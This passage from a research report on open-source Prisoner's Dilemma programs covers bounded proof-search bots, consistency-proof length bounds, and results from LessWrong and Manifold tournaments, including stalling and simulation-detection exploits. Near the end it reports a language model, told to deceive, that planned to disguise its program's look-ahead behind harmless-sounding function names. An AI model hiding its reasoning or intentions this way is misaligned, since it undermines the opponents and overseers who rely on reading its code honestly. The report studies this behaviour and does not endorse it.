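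Their argument swaps "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, including inside the two programs. This turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC. The statement DUPOC tries to prove, "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC", becomes "DUPOC defects against CUPOD", which is what CUPOD tries to prove. If the swap also turns every valid proof into a valid proof of the same length, the two searches must succeed or fail together, and since they can't both succeed, they both fail.

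Most proof systems don't guarantee that the swap preserves proof length. As Critch and colleagues pointed out, swapping the actions in the two programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. If the system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, for example, a fact about one action may take a few more symbols to prove than the matching fact about the other. At some budgets, one proof might then fit while the other doesn't.

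Duclaux and colleagues designed their system to avoid this. It adds two action symbols to Peano Arithmetic and an axiom that one is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The system includes the axiom in both orders, so swapping the symbols doesn't add a step to any proof. The names of programs inside proofs also contain the action symbols, so the swap turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's. The result is a theorem about this system, and another system might give a different outcome at some budgets.

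The argument also works only if the budgets are equal. If DUPOC has budget m and CUPOD has budget n, the swap produces a different match, in which CUPOD has budget m and DUPOC has budget n.

### The cost of proving that a search fails

When a search of k symbols fails, another program may need to prove that it failed. Duclaux and colleagues showed that such a proof can take more than k symbols. Their example, AntiBot, searches up to k symbols for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

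AntiBot can't find a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be of a false statement. Its search therefore fails and it defects. Any proof that the search fails and AntiBot defects must be longer than k symbols, because otherwise the search would have found it.

The same difficulty affects programs that look much simpler. CupodTrollBot, for example, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is identical to CUPOD(k)'s. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DUPOC(k)'s text is different, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates.

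A person can see this immediately, but DUPOC must prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails. To do so, it must prove both that the texts differ and that the proof system has no contradiction that CupodTrollBot's search could reach. If the system contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including that the texts are identical.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove that it is free of contradictions altogether. It can prove that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols, since there are only finitely many texts of that length to check. The question is how short the proof can be. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, describes two bounds:

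- The proof needs at least about n^ε symbols, for some positive constant ε. Harvey Friedman proved this in 1979. (This ε has nothing to do with the probability in the grounded FairBot.)
- A proof exists whose length is at most a polynomial in n.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives the polynomial bound for Peano Arithmetic, and *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) gives it for a large class of similar systems. Neither bound determines whether about n symbols are enough, and Duclaux and colleagues know of no answer. DUPOC and CupodTrollBot both cooperate if the proof DUPOC needs is at most k symbols long. Otherwise DUPOC defects and gets 5 against a program that cooperates with it.

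A time-limited simulator needs a larger budget than its opponent's to simulate that opponent until it times out. Bounded proof searchers face a similar problem, but nobody knows exactly how much extra budget they need, or whether an equal budget might sometimes be enough.

Giving only DUPOC a longer budget solves the problem. If CupodTrollBot keeps its budget k and DUPOC's budget is a large enough polynomial in k, the proof fits within DUPOC's budget, assuming both use the same proof system. Pudlák thinks it very plausible that a sufficiently weaker system has no polynomial-length proofs that a stronger one is free of short contradictions. Proving this would show that P ≠ NP, so he expects it to be extremely difficult.

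The open question affects useful programs as well as contrived ones. It leaves undecided 9 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues analysed most fully. They also built a bounded PrudentBot, which exploits AlwaysCooperate when k is large. To cooperate with DUPOC, it must first prove that DUPOC's search fails against AlwaysDefect. The answer to the open question determines whether PrudentBot and DUPOC both cooperate or both defect, and whether two PrudentBots do. Barasz and colleagues' unbounded PrudentBot avoided this problem by using a stronger proof system for the check involving AlwaysDefect.

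### Very unequal budgets

The same bounds imply that DUPOC and CUPOD both defect when CUPOD's budget is far longer than DUPOC's. The following argument is original. To cooperate, DUPOC would have to prove that CUPOD's long search fails, which would also show that the system has no contradiction of nearly that length. By Friedman's bound, such a proof is too long for DUPOC, so DUPOC defects. By checking every text that DUPOC could have searched, CUPOD can prove that DUPOC defects, so CUPOD defects too.

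If DUPOC has a much larger budget than CUPOD, CUPOD finds no proof that DUPOC defects, so it cooperates. DUPOC can check every text that CUPOD searches and prove that CUPOD cooperates, so it cooperates too.

Limited simulators with different defaults follow the same pattern, but their budgets only have to differ by slightly more than the simulation overhead. In bounded proof search, the gap may have to be vastly larger. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols, so a proof that checks each one separately is impossibly long. Shorter proofs may exist, but this argument doesn't provide them.

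### Opponents that are hard to analyse

Even when a short proof exists, a program may not find it in reasonable time. If it searches by trying texts in alphabetical order, the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For this reason, Oesterheld considered simulation more efficient. Critch and colleagues replied that Löb's theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second.

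That shortcut requires knowing roughly what opponent to expect. Critch and colleagues acknowledged a trade-off between search speed and the variety of programs the search can handle. They conjectured that two DUPOCs with better search methods could run on an ordinary computer, but left this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do instead of running the searches, which was impractical.

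A harder problem is an opponent whose code isn't suited to proof at all. DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to verify. Critch and colleagues saw some benefit in this, because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can analyse.

Someone who builds a large neural network may not have such an option, if Cooper and colleagues are right that it may be impossible to prove what the network will output. A DUPOC would then defect against the network no matter how reliably it cooperated, and a CUPOD would cooperate with the network even if it always defected.

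Duclaux and colleagues accept that their small programs are very different from large language models. They suggest that interpretability research, which studies the computations inside neural networks, could identify features that would let other programs predict a model's behaviour. Such predictions might be useful even if they aren't proofs, but DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation depends on proofs that are never wrong.

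## What tournaments and program-writing experiments show

Programmers have run simulators against each other in several public contests, whereas Duclaux and colleagues did not run their proof searches. The contests had actual time limits, and entrants had to decide how to handle them without knowing which programs they would face.

### Ten seconds and one move

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma contest on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. Each entrant submitted a function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). If it ran over, crashed or returned anything else, it scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had met a defector. Mennen intended this rule to stop anyone from gaining by running over time or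 by tricking an opponent into doing so.

Before the contest, a participant noticed a gap in the rule. If a defector's opponent overran, the defector got 1 point, as it would from mutual defection, but the opponent got 0 instead of 1. Lowering a rival's score is useful in a contest with a single winner. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists 21 entries, including Quinn's program S, which was built to use this gap. S cooperated with plain unconditional cooperators. Against everyone else, it slept for nine seconds and then defected. S stayed within the time limit, but an opponent that ran it twice needed 18 seconds.

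A program called T exceeded the time limit in one match. It began by running its opponent twice against a disguised program that always defects. T scored 0, but would have scored 1 if it had defected on time. This is the only match result that participants attributed to the time limit.

Quinn had also heard that some entrants might delete the sleep command from an opponent's code before running it. S therefore included a timing check after the sleep to detect such a simulation, though this was unlikely to work. Nobody seems to have deleted the command, so the check made no difference.

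Other simulators were better prepared than T. The four longest programs all used threads, which let one part of a program track the time while another part runs the opponent. Several entrants used threads this way to stop a slow simulation and defect. P, one of the four, still had a problem with nesting and crashed whenever the program it was simulating tried to run code itself. The rules scored a crash like an overrun, so P did badly against the opponents it was meant to analyse.

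The contest provides little evidence about whether grounded simulators cooperate in practice. K was a version of MimicBot, the 2013 name for the grounded FairBot, with an extra check that the opponent could reproduce its own text. K's author expected it to meet many other mimics and cooperate with them, but K defected against everyone in the official run.

Another program, N, was designed to catch mimics that limited their depth by changing their own text. Its author expected some of them to pick a random level at the start, then pass on a shorter version of themselves without the code for picking one. N compared the sizes of the two versions and defected if they differed. N's tricks worked on a few opponents, but these were mostly simpler programs than the ones its author had in mind.

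The top three places went to programs that ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Such programs move immediately and opponents can't stall them, but their success was largely luck. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 in the same run. When a participant repeated the contest 100 times, the three random programs averaged third, sixth and seventh place, and S came first.

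Stalling probably explains little of S's lead, because an opponent that overran the time limit gave S no more points than one that defected. S gained more from opponents that tested it only against an unconditional cooperator. It cooperated in that test, so they cooperated with it in the real match. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld called the text-based tricks in this early contest "a little bit nonsense", since many of them had little to do with the strategic problem.

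### Using a timeout to recognise a simulator

A 2014 tournament on the same site had eleven bots and 100-round matches, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The bots could run each other but not read each other's code. The tournament again had a fixed time limit, but the penalty for exceeding it was milder than in 2013.

Since the bots couldn't read code, some of them tested an opponent by timing its answer. DavidMonRoBot checked whether its opponent was "dumb", meaning that it didn't simulate anyone, by running it against TimeoutBot, a program designed to use up the time of any program that simulated it. An opponent that never simulated others answered quickly, while one that ran TimeoutBot got stuck until DavidMonRoBot's own timer ended the test.

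DavidMonRoBot played tit for tat against simulators. Against dumb bots, it looked a few rounds ahead for the most profitable moves, which usually included defecting in the last round. It limited its simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so bots simulating it would be less likely to time out.

The test has an obvious weakness. A simulator with a short timer of its own gives up on TimeoutBot and answers before the test ends, so it looks dumb. A bot can also simulate in some rounds and not in others, and this led to the worst failure between two simulators in the tournament. DavidMonRoBot's opponent was SimpleTFTSeer, which ran one simulation per round to find out what its opponent would do in round 100. As DavidMonRoBot's author reconstructed it, the match went wrong like this:

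1. In round 100, SimpleTFTSeer has no later round to look at, so it acts without simulating.
2. DavidMonRoBot's test therefore classifies it as dumb in that round, and DavidMonRoBot defects.
3. In round 1, SimpleTFTSeer simulates round 100, sees this defection and defects immediately.
4. DavidMonRoBot retaliates, and the two are stuck in mutual defection.

The author estimated the resulting loss at 200 of the 300 points that each bot would have earned from steady cooperation. This could happen without any simulation running out of time. SimpleTFTSeer predicted the last round correctly, but the outcome of that round depended on a timing test that gave the wrong answer.

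TwoFacedTit used a similar test. It ran its opponent against MirrorBot, the tournament's naive simulator, and cooperated if the run took more than 10 milliseconds. Otherwise it played tit for tat and defected in the last round. The test was meant as a crude check for whether the opponent was simulating TwoFacedTit. An opponent that naively simulated TwoFacedTit would also simulate MirrorBot, and the two would call each other until time ran out.

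The test depends only on how the opponent handles MirrorBot, so it gives the same result whether TwoFacedTit is really playing or running inside a simulation. That is an advantage here because TwoFacedTit, unlike ClockReader, behaves cooperatively toward a simulator in both cases. But the test can't distinguish a simulator from a bot that is slow for some other reason.

TwoFacedTit survived the first elimination round in 999 of 1,000 runs of the tournament. Its author suspected it did well mainly because it was similar to tit for tat.

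In the exceptional run, TwoFacedTit defected in round 50 against VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, and both defected for the rest of the match. In another run, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defected first, in round 43, with the same result. A participant who went through the logs could think of no explanation for TwoFacedTit's lapse except an abnormal processing time, since the bot made no random choices.

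VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot was especially vulnerable to such accidents. It defected whenever a simulation failed to finish or either player had defected in an earlier round, so one unfinished simulation could end cooperation for good. After the defection in round 43, the two bots would have finished with about 188 and 183 points instead of 300 each. That was enough to change which bots reached the next stage.

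### Simulating only later rounds

A repeated game with a known last round offers a way to end the regress without random numbers or a shared counter. A participant in the 2014 tournament described a bot that works like this:

```
LookAhead(opponent, round, history):
    if anyone has defected so far:
        return Defect
    if round is 98:
        simulate the opponent in rounds 99 and 100,
            assuming that both players cooperate until then
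        if it defects in either, or a simulation times out:
            return Defect
    return Cooperate
```

When two copies of the bot meet, each simulates how the other would play rounds 99 and 100. The bot runs no simulations in those rounds, so the simulated copy doesn't start another simulation. Both copies cooperate for all 100 rounds.

An opponent also can't gain by defecting. If it defects in round 98, it gains 2 points but loses at least 4 over the last two rounds. If it cooperates until round 98 but would defect after that, the bot predicts this and defects in all three remaining rounds. A timeout counts as defection, so stalling in the last rounds doesn't help either.

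The same principle works for any bot that simulates only rounds later than its own. Each nested call has a higher round number than the call above it, and no round comes after 100. If both bots look one round ahead, a chain that starts in round 97 runs like this:

```
A in round 97
    B in round 98
        A in round 99
            B in round 100  →  acts without simulating
```

The round number limits the depth of simulation, as the counter does in DepthLimited, but the programmers don't have to agree on it because the rules of the game supply it. The chain of simulations can end even if only one bot looks ahead. Suppose A simulates only later rounds, while B simulates A in the current round. The round number then rises at every second level, so the chain still ends. It may not end if B simulates an earlier round or gets into a loop that doesn't involve A.

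Simulations that are guaranteed to end can still take too long to run. If both bots simulate every later round separately, a bot in round 100 makes no further calls, a bot in round 99 makes one, and each earlier round doubles the total. By this report's own calculation, a bot in round 1 would trigger about 6 × 10²⁹ runs. SimpleTFTSeer avoided this by looking only at the last round, and LookAhead avoided it by waiting until round 98.

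### Disqualification and a built-in timer

The next contest, *Which &lt;=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, ran on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on the outcome. It had no known last round, because each match lasted a random number of games from 1 to 100. Each JavaScript program received its opponent's code and a function for running code. A program that took more than one second lost the whole tournament, and the organiser then removed it, reset all scores and started again.

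People submitted 62 programs. The organiser excluded eight before the start, mostly for interfering with shared variables, and removed another twelve during play. None of those twelve had exceeded the time limit. Most had syntax errors, a few returned an invalid result, and one was disqualified "for daring to simulate" another entry. The simulated entry was presumably the one that shut down the entire tournament whenever it detected that it was inside a simulation, which got its simulator disqualified. A program that stalled when simulated could have done the same by making its simulator exceed the time limit.

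Two entries look like attempts at this. One cooperated and the other defected, and both then set a 750-millisecond timer. If the timer had delayed their answers, any opponent that ran one of them twice would have needed 1.5 seconds and been eliminated from the tournament. But this JavaScript command only schedules something for later, and the program returns its answer without waiting, so the tournament included no working stall of this kind.

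The winning program, by an entrant called Multicore, simulated its opponent to predict what the opponent would do now and what it would do over the next two games if Multicore's program defected twice. If the opponent would cooperate now and punish both defections, the program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected.

In these simulations, the opponent played against a plain tit-for-tat program instead of Multicore's own program. If the opponent were also a simulator, it would be simulating tit for tat, which doesn't simulate anything, so the chain would end there. This approach has the same drawback as A₂'s in the earlier example of numbered programs, because an opponent that recognises the stand-in can treat it better than it treats the real program.

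Multicore's program cooperated if an error occurred. This fallback didn't help against a slow opponent, because an error handler in JavaScript can't interrupt code that is still running. The program had no timer, so it depended on its opponents' code finishing quickly. A public entry with a similar plan defected after an error, but it was among the entries removed for a syntax error, so the contest can't show which fallback works better.

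Filan, who came third, recalled that with the time limit and short programs, simple checks of the opponent's text were better than nothing for entrants who couldn't fit in anything smarter.

For a sequel, Manifold replaced disqualification with a smaller penalty and supplied a safer simulation function. A bot's author chooses a time limit in milliseconds for each simulation, and the function returns 1 for cooperation, 0 for defection, or "null" if the simulation reaches the limit. A bot therefore doesn't need its own timer to distinguish a timeout from a defection, though an invalid answer also produces null and so looks the same as a timeout.

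The function was slow because it started a separate process for each simulation. One entrant found that, with a limit of 200 milliseconds, it regularly timed out even on simple bots, and concluded that simulation was unreliable under these rules. A faster computer might have helped with simple bots, but two simulators with the same limit would still both time out and play their defaults, as in the budget model.

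### How the rules shape the results

The contests differ most in what happens to the two players when one program overruns:

| Contest | Limit | Program that overruns | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 contest | 10 seconds | scores as if it had cooperated | scores as if it had met a defector |
| Manifold, first contest | 1 second | loses the whole tournament | plays a restarted tournament without it |
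| Manifold, second contest | 1 second | gets 0 for the game | gets 3 for the game |

A defector that stalls against a simulator with no timer gets 1 point under the 2013 rules, the same as from mutual defection. In the first Manifold contest, it eliminates a rival. In the second, it gets 3 points instead of 1, so the rules directly reward it for making its opponent late. A program that is sensible under one set of rules can therefore be risky under another, and a win in one contest is weak evidence of how the same program would do in the next.

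Tournament scoring also differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player cares only about its own payoff. In some of the 2014 runs, a bot called TatForTit defected against CheeseBot three rounds before the end. It finished the match with 298 points instead of 300, while CheeseBot got 293. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have no reason to give up 2 points to take 7 from a rival, but doing so knocked CheeseBot out of the tournament. Quinn's nine-second sleep followed the same logic. Participants complained about this in 2013 and 2014, and one suggested giving every entrant a reward that depended only on their own score.

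The contests also had few entrants, all of them self-selected. Many entrants in 2013 didn't know Scheme, and several submitted very simple programs for that reason. Rerunning a contest removes some of the luck but doesn't add new opponents. In 2014, 963 of the 1,000 runs followed the same path because most of the bots made no random choices. The contests are better evidence of what can go wrong, such as a missing timer or a misread timeout, than of which strategy is best.

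### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write the programs, which makes larger experiments possible. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had pairs of models play ten "meta-rounds" against each other. In each meta-round, each model read its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words, and turned it into a Python function. The two functions then played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a small grid and can gain by taking each other's coins. The researchers told some models only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times with the model Kimi-K2.

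Each function received the opponent's current code as text, so a regress was possible if both functions ran the code they received. The paper does not report whether any function did this. It also doesn't mention any endless loops, time limits for the functions, depth limits or default actions after a timeout. It therefore can't show how often model-written programs get into a regress, or how they would deal with one.

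The design gave the programs little reason to simulate each other, because the model had already studied the opponent's last program before writing its own, and the programs had access to the moves of earlier rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that the programs' use of the opponent's code while playing was highest in the first meta-round, when the model had no earlier program to study, and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat.

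The paper does describe one program as simulating its opponent, written by a model with instructions to deceive in the Coin Game. For each of its possible moves, the program worked out the opponent's reply, then chose the move with the best result. The model had read the opponent's previous program, identified the simple greedy rule it followed, and written its own version of that rule. The program used this version instead of running the opponent's submitted code. The calculation always stops after one reply, so it can't lead to a regress. But the rule may be out of date, because the opponent may have changed its program since. The model also planned to hide the look-ahead from the opponent behind harmless-sounding function names.

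In a separate experiment, another model, DeepSeek-V3, was asked to write programs that use text searches and other simple checks to cooperate with similar programs. The instructions recommended a default action, such as playing tit for tat or defecting, for when these checks were inconclusive. This default is for unclear program text, not for a simulation that has run out of time.

These programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over ten 20-round matches, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both players had cooperated in the round before. Tit for tat would also cooperate in all of those cases, so the figures don't show how much comparing code contributed. A one-shot game would separate the effect of comparing code from that of copying moves, since the programs would have no earlier moves to copy. To test for regress as well, an experimenter would have to let the programs run each other's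 code, vary their time limits and record every timeout.
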